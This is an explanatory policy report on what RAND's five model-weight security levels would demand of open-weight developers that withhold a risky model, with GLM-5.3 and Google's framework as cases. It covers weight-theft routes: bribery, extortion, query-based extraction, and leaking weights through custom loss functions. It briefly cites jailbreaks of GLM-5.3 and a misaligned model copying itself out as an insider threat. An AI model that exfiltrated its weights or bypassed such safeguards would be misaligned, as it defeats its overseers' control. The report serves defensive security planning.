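# What RAND's Model-Weight Security Levels Would Require of Open-Weight Developers That Withhold a Model

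## What are RAND's security levels, and when do they apply to open-weight developers?

RAND's security levels are five grades of protection, numbered SL1 to SL5, for the weights of advanced AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds a copy can run the model without its maker's restrictions. The levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report by the RAND Corporation, an American nonprofit research organisation. The report ties each level to a class of attacker it should stop, from a lone amateur at SL1 to the top-priority operation of a powerful state at SL5.

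RAND's security levels suit companies that keep their weights secret. Open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai normally publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so they have no need to guard them. The levels start to matter to such a developer when it withholds a model that it judges too dangerous to publish.

### What a copy of the weights is worth

Weights are stored as one or more very large files. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai introduced in August 2026, has 753 billion parameters (another word for weights), according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026). At one or two bytes per parameter, the model takes up roughly 0.75 to 1.5 terabytes. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, puts the minimum compressed size at 217 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Nevo and colleagues counted on file size to help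 the defender, since a very large file is harder to copy unnoticed.

The weights file is worth stealing because most of the expense of AI development has already gone into it. Nevo and colleagues cite reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Rebuilding such a model takes computing power, data and training methods, but a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. Nevo and colleagues put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), or under a cent per thousand words. The architecture, which is the structure that training fills with numbers, is hard to keep secret because many engineers have to know it, one of them could memorize it and take it elsewhere, and a thief might work it out from the weights.

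*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on the theft of research know-how, notes that a stolen training technique is useful only to someone with the machines, data and engineers to apply it, whereas anyone who obtains a stolen weight file can immediately run it or train it further without any research of their own.

An open-weight developer has probably already revealed the architecture of a model it withholds, because the model is likely to resemble its predecessors, and anyone who downloads those also learns how to run them. This inference is not RAND's, but if it holds, a thief who stole the weights would need only computing power to run the model.

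Serving and modifying a frontier model still takes substantial computing power and skill, so the danger lies mainly with well-resourced actors, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai. But the framework adds that such an actor can strip out the safeguards and pass the altered model on to people who could not have altered it themselves.

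Someone who steals a model's weights can easily remove the safeguards built into them. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can undo this with further training. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes research in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to reverse such protections. Restrictions outside the weights, such as account checks and user monitoring, don't apply to a stolen copy.

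Publishing the weights gives everyone the same freedom, and the developer cannot take it back. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model, which deters casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a determined person can still find a copy that somebody stored or re-hosted. The developer also cannot monitor use or cut off a user, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists among the distinctive properties of open weights. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. A developer that withholds a model can still choose either option, unless someone steals the weights and leaks them publicly.

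### Five classes of attacker, five levels

Nevo and colleagues sorted attack operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access available to the attackers. Each security level's goal is based on the class with the same number.

| Class and level | Attackers | People | Time | Budget | Head start | Goal of the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
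| OC1, SL1 | Amateurs | 1, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2, SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no access to the target | Can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
| OC3, SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have access instead | Can likely thwart crime syndicates or insiders |
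| OC4, SL4 | Leading state-backed groups, standard operations | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | Can likely thwart most standard operations of this kind |
| OC5, SL5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | Could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations |

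Nevo and colleagues offer labels such as "cybercrime syndicates" only as illustrations. Where a label conflicts with the figures in a class's definition, the definition applies. The attacker classes are points along a continuum, and each includes all the capabilities of the lower ones.

Each budget covers a single operation and excludes what the attacker already has. For OC4, $10 million spread over 100 people for a year is $100,000 per person, which pays for salaries and little else. The tools, tapped cables and legal cover come from years of earlier state spending. Nevo and colleagues therefore warn against using an attack's market price to estimate how difficult it is for a state. A state that has already built the tool pays only the small extra cost of using it again. The leading nations can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

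OC3 includes both criminal gangs and insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher. The researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a gang but already has access. Nevo and colleagues group the two because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though the measures overlap only in part. Since insiders fall under OC3, SL2 does not cover them at all, and Nevo and colleagues call them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

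RAND does not claim certainty at any level, and its wording is weakest at SL5. At SL1 through SL4, a system "can likely thwart" its attackers, though at SL2 and SL4 this applies only to most of them. At SL5, it "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart them.

All five classes leave out pressure from a developer's own government. In their analysis of state attackers, Nevo and colleagues mostly assume that a foreign government is trying to copy the weights in secret. They note that a developer will have a much harder time if its own country's intelligence services habitually use state power at home.

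### How RAND built the scheme

The levels are based largely on expert judgement. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 people: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies (eight of them in information security), six government security specialists, six prominent figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts with experience at frontier developers, and two insider-threat specialists.

RAND compiled 38 attack vectors from these interviews and published sources. Each is a distinct technique that brings an attacker closer to the weights, and they fall into nine categories. Four cover familiar kinds of hacking, namely running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access-control system, and bypassing it. A fifth covers attacks peculiar to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The other four are unusual routes to data (such as eavesdropping or reading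 a machine's electromagnetic emissions), physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate. RAND included a vector if there was evidence of real use, if a majority of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that are not public.

The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each score covers a range of 20 percentage points, from 1 for a chance of success of up to 20% to 5 for more than 80%. Tricking an employee into giving up access scores 3 for amateurs and 5 for OC3 and above. Planting a job candidate scores 1 for the three lowest classes, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

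Each score rates one operation against an average technology company protected at SL1. An operation counts as a success if it moves the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. The published scores only roughly represent the middle of expert opinion, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers.

Nevo and colleagues used the scores as a starting point, assigning each defence to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack vector it addresses. By that rule, defences against planted job candidates would begin at SL4. Further rounds with the experts led to adjustments, partly to add overlapping layers in case one defence fails.

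RAND does not give totals for the whole table, but they can be counted using the same cut-off. Of the 38 vectors, 10 score above 1 for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The vector added at OC5 is military takeover. The largest increase is from OC2 to OC3, which adds 14 vectors, including bribery, extortion and direct physical access to sensitive machines. OC4 and OC5 add fewer new vectors, but attackers at those levels are much better at using the earlier ones.

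### The goal of a level and its benchmark

"SL3" can mean either the goal, a system that likely thwarts OC3 attackers, or the benchmark, RAND's list of the measures it estimates to be the minimum for reaching that goal. The benchmarks are cumulative, so the list for SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2. Nevo and colleagues call the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expect security teams to adapt them.

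*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose safety framework promises security "generally aligned with" RAND's levels, but a footnote says this means RAND's goals and principles, not its concrete measures. The reviewers rightly call the qualifier vague. An outsider can check a list of measures item by item, but checking a goal is harder because it requires a realistic attempt to steal the weights by people about as capable as the attackers in question. However, a developer might reach the goal through measures RAND did not list, which Nevo and colleagues expressly allow.

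An industry group has begun to turn RAND's guidance for the top level, SL5, into a standard. The preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), keeps RAND's assumption of an attacker with 1,000 people and $1 billion. RAND dealt only with theft of the weights, but the draft also covers tampering and loss of access, and it counts a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a form of insider threat.

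Whichever meaning a developer adopts, it cannot make up for a hole in one place with extra strength in another. The reason is that the vectors often work as separate routes to the same file. Suppose an attacker can try several independent routes, with chances of success p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

which can never be smaller than the largest single p. Spending on the other routes lowers the total only as far as that floor.

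RAND's scores suggest where a developer's security might be weakest. Bribery scores 4 for OC3, meaning it has a 60–80% chance of helping the operation. Patching every server would not lower that chance if the company ignored its staff. Nevo and colleagues also describe an organisation that protects its weights comprehensively while a less secure copy exists elsewhere, which a thief would take instead.

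### Where the experts disagreed

According to RAND (2024), the experts agreed far more about defending against weak attackers than against strong ones. Their views on the SL1 and SL2 benchmarks were close. For SL3, they disagreed over details. Some wanted the benchmark slightly higher or lower, and some would have added or dropped a few measures. They disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some held that the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every class of attacker, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

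The two views cannot both be right, and public evidence is a poor basis for choosing between them. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the great majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. Someone who reasons only from known incidents will therefore underestimate what states can do, and the people who know more cannot easily show their evidence.

Experts disagreed about two practical questions that apply across the levels. The first was how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts that number sharply, for example to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The second was whether to use output limits, which cap how much data may leave the system that holds the weights. Some considered these limits extremely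 useful and little burden, while others considered them ineffective and severely disruptive to legitimate work. Even when experts agreed that a measure should be on a list, they often disagreed about how much it contributed to security.

Experts firmly agreed on a few points. They generally regarded insiders as a significant source of risk. Many independently stressed modern, well-run basic infrastructure, without which the other measures work badly. They saw confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, as the strategic next step, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

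RAND also presented the scores as estimates of feasibility at the time, and marked several vectors as liable to change very quickly. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, later warned that AI models would increasingly empower less-resourced attackers, and that has happened. In 2024 the experts gave an amateur a score of 1 for finding and exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3 can build complete software attacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Still, anyone with the hardware can now download and run the model, so a score of 1 looks too low.

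RAND has kept its definitions of the five attacker classes, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted unchanged in July 2026. Their new feasibility ratings concern know-how rather than weights. An OC2 attacker is still one capable person with several weeks and $10,000, but that person can now do more. The goals of the security levels still apply, but the benchmarks are based on what each class could do in 2024, so they probably protect against somewhat less than they did, especially at the lower levels.

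### When the levels apply to an open-weight developer

RAND limited its study to models whose weights are critical to secure, for reasons such as danger to public safety. It said that once a developer has made a model public, "there is no longer value in securing specific copies of it". RAND also said that the decision to publish future models should depend partly on whether their risks justify controlling access.

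The rule makes sense for published models, and it explains why work on weight security has offered little guidance to the companies that publish them. *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses RAND's levels but covers only closed weights, and the speaker calls open weights "a whole other situation". The rule, however, applies to each model rather than to the company. An open-weight developer that withholds a high-risk model has weights that are both dangerous and secret, so for that model it is in the same position as a closed developer. RAND did not work through this case, but it follows directly from how RAND set its scope.

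The scope may also include unassessed models, since RAND suggested that developers might apply security measures by default to those that are potentially risky. Every open-weight model goes through an unassessed period between the end of training and the decision to publish. If a developer waits for test results before protecting the weights, a dangerous model could already have spent weeks on poorly guarded machines.

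Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, as Cornelißen reports. Paying subscribers could already use the model through Z.ai's own service, according to ChinaTechNews, so working copies of the weights were on machines that answered outside requests. Z.ai published the weights on Hugging Face on 28 August. RAND's reasoning for protecting weights therefore applied to GLM-5.3 only during the two weeks before their release.

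RAND's guidance isn't binding, but under its scheme an open-weight developer that withholds a dangerous model has reason to track every copy of the weights, limit which employees can access them, and watch for employees stealing them, for as long as the model stays secret. It had no reason to do this while it published everything. Some security may already be in place, since the developer may have customer data to protect, and many of the experts told RAND that organisations of all kinds already have much of SL1 and SL2.

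## Which level would a withheld high-risk model need?

RAND's levels show roughly what it takes to stop each class of attacker, but they do not "imply what security outcomes are required" (RAND, 2024). The developer has to decide which attackers it needs to stop for a particular model. RAND advised developers to consider what the model can do, whether it threatens national security or competitiveness, and whether people can already get comparable capabilities elsewhere.

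A developer that withholds a model because criminals or terrorists might misuse it probably needs SL3. A developer that withholds a model able to automate AI research needs at least SL4, and perhaps SL5. These are this report's answers, not RAND's, and they are based on whom the developer wants to keep the weights from and who could give those people a copy. They also assume that no equally capable model is about to become public, because if one is, even excellent security would achieve little.

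### Levels that Google and an industry group have proposed

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve AI developers that had published safety frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These frameworks link a model's dangerous capabilities to the protections its developer will apply. In 2024 RAND observed that such frameworks did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. Google now attaches a security level to each of its main capability thresholds.

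Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models but keeps its stronger Gemini models closed. In September 2026 it went further and withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the company's rules for such models. According to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* (2026), version 3.1 of the framework came out in April 2026 and was still the newest edition in late September. That version defines five "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the developer takes precautions.

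| What the model can do | Google's level | Google's reason for protecting it | Google's reason for not going higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, so a leak could be highly damaging | The people it helps most are unlikely to be able to steal it as an OC3 group could |
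| Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add severe harm | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want it | Automated defence and social adaptation can limit the harm, and more security would slow innovation |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations (exploratory) | 2+ | Misuse could cause severe harm on a large scale | The harm builds slowly and society can defend itself |
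| Speed up AI progress well beyond historical rates | 3 | A thief could advance faster to still more powerful models, with lasting effects | The speed-up comes from models built into a workflow, so the weights alone are worth less |
| Replace any team at Google that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more powerful models, perhaps with no defence against them | Google accepts substantial costs to innovation here |

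Level 2+ is Google's addition to RAND's scale. It starts from SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google's examples include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team, and 24-hour incident response. RAND's SL3 is aimed at the same attackers, but Google doesn't mention measures that stop one person from acting alone until level 3. At level 2+, an employee who has passed the background check might still be able to copy the weights alone.

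Google adopts RAND's goals and principles but not its benchmarks, a qualifier that reviewers of safety frameworks have called vague. A model at Google's level 4 therefore need not have every measure on RAND's SL4 list. Google describes its levels as the minimum that the whole field should apply, but it may accept weaker security that matches how other developers protect similar models, or decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. For "tracked" capabilities, which could cause significant but not severe harm, it recommends no numbered level.

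The SL5 Task Force, the industry group behind the draft SL5 standard, considered who would need SL5, the highest level. Thiergart and colleagues describe a primary use as protecting a lab that is approaching fully automated AI research. They expect such a lab to earn more from using its model internally and less from selling access. They also think rapid self-improvement could have large geopolitical effects, which would give states strong reasons to steal the model or stop a rival from having it. The Task Force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Each lab would set its own capability threshold.

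Google and the Task Force are thus one level apart on much the same capability. RAND distinguishes the two levels by whether the developer should expect an ordinary operation by a leading state or one of the few that a state treats as a top priority.

### Whom the developer wants to keep the weights from

An open-weight developer would normally publish its models, and it withholds one because it does not want certain people to have it. That suggests a consistency test: its security should stop those people from getting the weights. If it doesn't, the developer gives up the benefits of publishing and they get the model anyway. RAND does not propose this test, which covers only what would make withholding the model effective, not whether the developer was right to withhold it.

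A developer may withhold a model because it could help criminals attack computer systems, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 for two weeks. The hackers who might misuse such a model are also well placed to steal its weights. RAND puts many of the best-known criminal hacking groups in OC3, so the model needs SL3. If the developer also fears state hackers, the model needs SL4.

Google stops at 2+ for this capability because it expects defenders to adapt. That may well make a leak less harmful in the long run, but defenders need time to find and repair the flaws that such a model exposes. The developer gives them that time by keeping the weights from attackers. The prospect of adaptation is therefore a better reason to release the model eventually than to let criminals have it early.

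SL1 or SL2 would be enough for a model that helps unskilled people make biological weapons if the developer only had to stop those people from breaking in. Someone who needs a model's help with laboratory work is unlikely to also be an expert hacker, and a lone amateur with little money belongs in OC1. Google similarly says that the people such a model helps most are unlikely to pose a threat at the level of OC3.

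This reasoning is incomplete, because it implies that a developer could protect a model less if its likely misusers were less capable. RAND's OC3 includes well-resourced terrorist organisations, which might both want the model and be able to steal it. A bigger problem is that people who could never steal the weights themselves may still get them from someone who did.

If a model can automate AI research, the main worry is theft by a powerful group such as a hostile state. Using the model to build better ones takes a great deal of computing power, so an amateur with a stolen copy could do little. The test therefore points to at least SL4, the lowest level meant to stop state-backed groups.

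Whether it points to SL5 depends on how much the model would add to what a state already has. Even the leading states can run only a few OC5 operations, and they have little reason to spend one on a model no better than their own. If the withheld model is the first of its kind, the Task Force's assumption of a top-priority attack is reasonable. If it trails the best closed models by some months, SL4 is easier to defend, although a state without access to those models might still want it badly. (What SL5 demands, and whether anyone can meet it, is a separate problem.)

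| Why the developer withholds the model | Level if the misusers must steal it themselves | Level if someone else may leak it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals could attack computer systems | SL3 | SL3 |
| Unskilled people could make biological weapons | SL1 or SL2 | SL3 |
| A rival power could automate AI research | SL4 or SL5 | SL4 or SL5 |

### One leak reaches everyone

If a developer protects the biological model at SL2, which does not cover insiders or criminal gangs, an insider or a gang could copy the weights and post them online, perhaps out of conviction or spite, or because the company refused to pay a ransom. An amateur who could not have broken in would then need only a download link and enough rented computing power to run the model.

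So the skill of the eventual misuser is a poor guide to the security level a model needs. The level depends on the weakest thief who could succeed, because any thief may publish the weights and make the model available to everyone. A model that a developer wants to keep from the general public therefore needs at least SL3, the lowest level meant to stop insiders and professional gangs. The developer would have to meet the goal of SL3, and following RAND's 2024 benchmark may no longer be enough to do that.

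RAND's feasibility scores support putting the floor there. Nevo and colleagues score bribery and extortion at 1 out of 5 for OC2 attackers and 4 for OC3. Vulnerabilities in AI software score 2 for OC2 and 4 for OC3. The scores are for a company with only basic protection, but they show how much the threat grows when attackers include gangs and insiders. RAND also cites one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked publicly and irreversibly.

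Even SL3 leaves some risk, and RAND points out that the chance of at least one successful attack rises with the number of attempts. If a system has an 80% chance of stopping each independent attempt (an illustrative figure, not a RAND estimate), the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A model that many attackers want therefore needs a larger security margin than an obscure one with the same capabilities.

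The same argument doesn't require every developer to reach SL4. A state could also steal the weights and publish them, but it usually has less reason to, because publishing a useful model would give up the state's advantage over countries that don't have it. SL4 therefore does much to keep a model from hostile states but adds less protection against misuse by the general public, which SL3 has already made harder.

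This is only a tendency. A state might publish a stolen model to hurt the developer's business or embarrass the developer's government, or it might pass the model to its own companies. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* warns that Chinese companies with access to unreleased American models could transfer their abilities into smaller, cheaper ones through distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. The original weights would stay secret, but many of the model's abilities could reach the market, and could become public if the company published the smaller model's weights.

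A state that steals a model could also have its copy stolen, and the developer has no control over how well the state guards it. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy investment in security, and it cites reporting that WikiLeaks obtained a trove of the CIA's hacking tools.

### How much the secrecy is worth

Rivals may soon publish an equally good model, which would leave the developer little reason to protect its own. RAND allows for this in its advice to consider whether comparable capabilities are already available, and Google may lower its recommended level when a model is not meaningfully different from public models with weaker security.

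A simple calculation, which is not RAND's, shows how much this matters. Let M be the average number of months until someone else makes an equally capable model's weights public. Let S be the average number of months until someone steals the withheld weights and posts them, if no one publishes an equal first. Suppose that the two events are independent and that each is as likely in one month as in the next. The capability becomes public when the first of them happens, which takes on average

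MS / (M + S) months.

With perfect security it would take M months, so theft costs the developer an average of

M − MS / (M + S) = M² / (M + S) months of secrecy.

When M is much smaller than S, this loss is close to M²/S. A developer with half the lead therefore stands to lose about a quarter as many months and has much less reason to pay for stronger security.

Suppose thieves would post the weights after 12 months on average at SL2, 60 months at SL3 and 120 months at SL4. These figures are invented, since nobody has published real ones. The delay grows proportionally less from SL3 to SL4 because SL4 mainly adds protection against states, which seldom have a reason to publish stolen weights.

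| Months until an equal model is public (M) | Expected months until the capability is public at SL2 | At SL3 | At SL4 | Gain from SL2 to SL3 | Gain from SL3 to SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| 48 | 9.6 | 26.7 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 7.6 |

On these numbers, a developer with a three-month lead gains about two weeks from SL3 and a couple more days from SL4. With a four-year lead, it gains more than 17 months from SL3 and almost eight more months from SL4.

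Moving from SL3 to SL4 can gain more time if the developer is worried about a hostile state. In that case, M is the time until the state has an equal model from another source, and S is the time until it steals the withheld model, whether or not it publishes the weights. Suppose the theft would take 12 months on average at SL3 and 60 at SL4. If the state is a year away from an equal model, moving from SL3 to SL4 delays its access to such a model by four months. In the table, the same move with the same one-year lead delays public access by less than one month.

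GLM-5.3 is an extreme case because it was kept secret for only two weeks. If we set M at half a month and S at 12, theft would have shortened that secrecy by less than a day on average, so a large investment in security would have been wasted. But this is easier to see afterwards, because a developer still testing a model often does not know whether it will withhold it for two weeks or permanently.

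What M counts also matters. Secret weights lose their value when other people can download an equal model, but they keep much of it when a rival only offers an equal model as a service, because the rival can still monitor users and refuse dangerous requests. Google compares a model with "other publicly available models", which could cover both kinds. An open-weight developer should be especially careful to distinguish them, because a closed competitor may have had the same capability for months without releasing its weights.

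How long secrecy remains useful depends on the threat. Defenders may need only a few months to repair the worst flaws that cyberattacks could exploit, and secrecy is less useful after that. Defences against biological weapons take longer to build, as Google acknowledges, so defenders can do less of the necessary work during a short delay, and a long delay remains useful.

### Can one developer's security matter alone?

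Google warns that its recommendations will be "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applies them. If one developer guards its model well but others with equally dangerous models do not, thieves can steal from the others instead.

The same formula shows how strong this objection is. Suppose that none of the five plans to publish, and that the four others are at SL2, where each would suffer a public leak after 12 months on average. The first leak among the four then comes after three months on average, so M is 3. By moving from SL2 to SL3, the fifth developer delays the capability becoming public by about two weeks. If the other four are already at SL3, the first leak among them comes after 15 months on average, and the same move by the fifth developer adds a delay of more than five months. The move costs the same in both cases, but the delay is over ten times as long when the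 others are at SL3.

I think this is a good argument for common standards, but a much weaker one for a single developer doing nothing. It doesn't apply when one developer is clearly ahead, because thieves can't get a comparable model elsewhere. When it does apply, it is as much an argument against withholding the model as against securing it. A developer that believes the capability will leak from a competitor within weeks should ask why it is withholding its own model. If it still thinks withholding is worthwhile, it must expect competitors' models to stay out of reach for some time, and in that case its own security matters too.

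Google's readiness to accept security that only matches what others apply is harder to defend, because every developer could use the others' weak security to excuse its own. The comparison should be with weights that people can already download. A competitor's badly guarded model is a danger, but its capability is not public until someone steals it.

### The cost to research

High security also slows down the people who work with the model. RAND expects SL4 to sacrifice significantly more productivity and convenience than the lower levels. Among the measures for SL4 and SL5, its experts argued most about those that would hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. Google gives the harm to innovation as a reason to stop at level 2+ for cyberattacks and manipulation.

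This burden may be smaller than it sounds for a company that normally publishes its models. The strict rules need to cover only the withheld model, and researchers can go on working freely with everything the company has released. Most people who use a model also don't need to be able to copy its weights. RAND thinks that restricted ways of working with the weights can greatly ease the conflict between security and productivity.

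The burden is hardest to avoid with a model that automates AI research, because the developer wants to use it as widely as possible in its own work. Google accepts a substantial burden in this case, and the consistency test supports doing so, because a hostile state could use the stolen model to automate its own research. For the other two models, if the illustrative figures are roughly right, a developer with a one-year lead would gain less than a month of extra protection against public misuse by accepting SL4's restrictions. Unless it also fears theft by a state, it would do better to put the effort into making SL3 work.

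## What would Level 3 change in how weights are stored and used?

At SL2, a developer controls who can access the weights, but people with access can still copy them. SL3 takes that ability away from nearly everyone. Even the researchers who trained the model normally work through interfaces that make copying difficult. A developer that withholds a model for fear of criminals or terrorists probably needs SL3.

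### What SL2 already requires

Under RAND's SL2 benchmark, the developer keeps weights on servers and off laptops. It encrypts the stored file with at least 256-bit encryption and holds the keys in a key management system rather than in a readable file. Weights never cross a public network unencrypted. Staff log in with a physical security key, and the system records each access in a log that nobody can edit.

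SL2 still allows many copies. A researcher may put the weights on another server for an experiment, as long as that copy gets the same protection. The developer must either block copies that break the rules or regularly search its network for them.

An open-weight developer that has never tracked its copies of the weights would have to start by searching for them. The search should also cover compressed versions and the snapshots saved during training. RAND doesn't list these separately, but a snapshot from the last days of training could be nearly as dangerous as the finished model.

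### Fewer copies, on dedicated machines

At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed stores. It may have separate copies for training, research and serving users. Each new full copy, such as one for a second data centre, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive like the chief information security officer.

An open-weight developer already has tools for uploading weights to public hosting sites and staff with the accounts to use them, which creates an extra problem that RAND does not discuss. A thief could use these tools to take the withheld model, or a careless employee could upload the wrong file. The developer should therefore keep the withheld model where its publishing tools cannot reach it. If it later decides to publish the model, it can treat the upload as one more copy that needs approval.

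The machines that hold the weights or their encryption keys must not run less secure software or serve other organisations, although cloud providers commonly share machines between customers. A developer that uses a cloud needs a network dedicated to sensitive data. RAND's example is AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for American government work, rather than standard AWS. Developers in other countries would need an equivalent.

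The building requirements also become stricter. At SL2, a standard cloud provider's data centre is enough. At SL3, every path from a public space to the machines must pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Guards must sweep the premises frequently for intruders (hourly, in RAND's example) and routinely for unauthorised devices (monthly).

RAND also says no third-party service may have access to the weights. A cloud provider can presumably supply the machines as long as it can't read what is on them. That is hard to guarantee while the model is running, because the machine has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing is meant to solve this, but RAND does not require it until SL4.

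The ban on third-party access would stop an open-weight developer from sending early copies of the withheld model to hosting companies, outside testers or the makers of software for running models, as it might normally do before a release. Testers could still query the model through an interface that the developer controls.

### Three ways to work with the weights

Every copy of the weights must sit behind at least one of the three kinds of interface RAND lists, or an equivalent. The security team may reject an option it considers too weak.

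People can use the weights **only through a fixed set of functions** that the security team has reviewed and approved as hard to misuse for copying the weights. For everyday use, a function takes in text and returns the model's answer, sometimes with the scores the model gave to possible next words.

Fine-tuning, or further training, needs two more functions. The first takes text in numerical form, runs it through the model and returns the results from the final layer. The researcher measures how far those results are from the desired ones and sends back a correction signal, called a gradient. The second function passes this gradient backwards through the model and returns the gradients for the inputs. The researcher never receives the weights, and the server would presumably make any changes to them itself.

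The review has to catch functions that leak the weights a little at a time. If a function returns even a single weight, a program can call it repeatedly until it has them all. RAND also warns against letting engineers supply their own formula for measuring the model's error, because they could easily use it to extract the weights.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly recommends that other software reach the model only through a narrow, hardened interface. But it cites research in which attackers recovered approximate weights or details of the architecture by sending a model many queries. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) says that this research obtained a model's final layer, which is a much smaller leak than a stolen file because one layer is not a working model. At SL3 the developer also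 limits how fast each account can query the model and looks for suspicious patterns across accounts.

Researchers upload code and data to a secure server through an input-only connection. Their code can do anything with the weights, but the results leave through a second connection that limits output. RAND suggests limiting total output per year to less than 1 percent of the size of the weights.

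**An isolated network** lets researchers work freely in a room where the computers have no outside connections, and guards make sure that no electronic devices enter or leave. The method relies on people being unable to carry much out in their heads or on paper. RAND considers it promising for the most flexible work, but expensive and hard to scale up.

| Interface | What a researcher can do | Habits it rules out |
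|---|---|---|
| Reviewed functions | Question the model and fine-tune it in approved ways | Opening the weights file, writing new training code that reads it |
| Limited output | Run any experiment on the server | Taking home a snapshot of the model or large sets of results |
| Isolated network | Anything, inside the room | Working from home, using online tools, bringing in a laptop or phone |

The interfaces would most disrupt interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model. RAND notes that popular software for interpretability and debugging satisfies none of the three options because it gives the user full access to the weights. A team could probably still run such tools on the output-limited server or in the isolated room, but not on an ordinary research machine.

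The output limit would also change what researchers save. Suppose one layer of a model produces 7,000 numbers for each token, at two bytes per number. Recording those numbers for a million tokens would take up 14 gigabytes (GB), far more than a researcher could take out in a month under any limit RAND suggests. The researcher would have to analyse the record on the server and take out only the findings.

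Any code that handles the weights must also use as little outside software as possible, and only software that is well established and highly trusted. This may be awkward for a developer that builds on fast-changing open-source tools. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail the stricter review at SL4 because they depend on so many other packages.

### Approval by two people and two layers of defence

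An engineer who can change the code behind these interfaces without anyone else's approval can remove the output limit or add a function that copies the weights. SL3 therefore requires at least two people to approve every update to sensitive code, and RAND stresses that nobody should be able to bypass this requirement with a "force submit" option or by opening the files directly. Security staff also review sensitive actions before they take effect, which may cause significant delays. Everyone must renew their access permissions periodically.

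The developer also keeps a read-only reference copy, called a gold image, of its security software and frequently compares the running software with it. A difference may be a mistake or a sign of a break-in, and the developer has to fix it either way.

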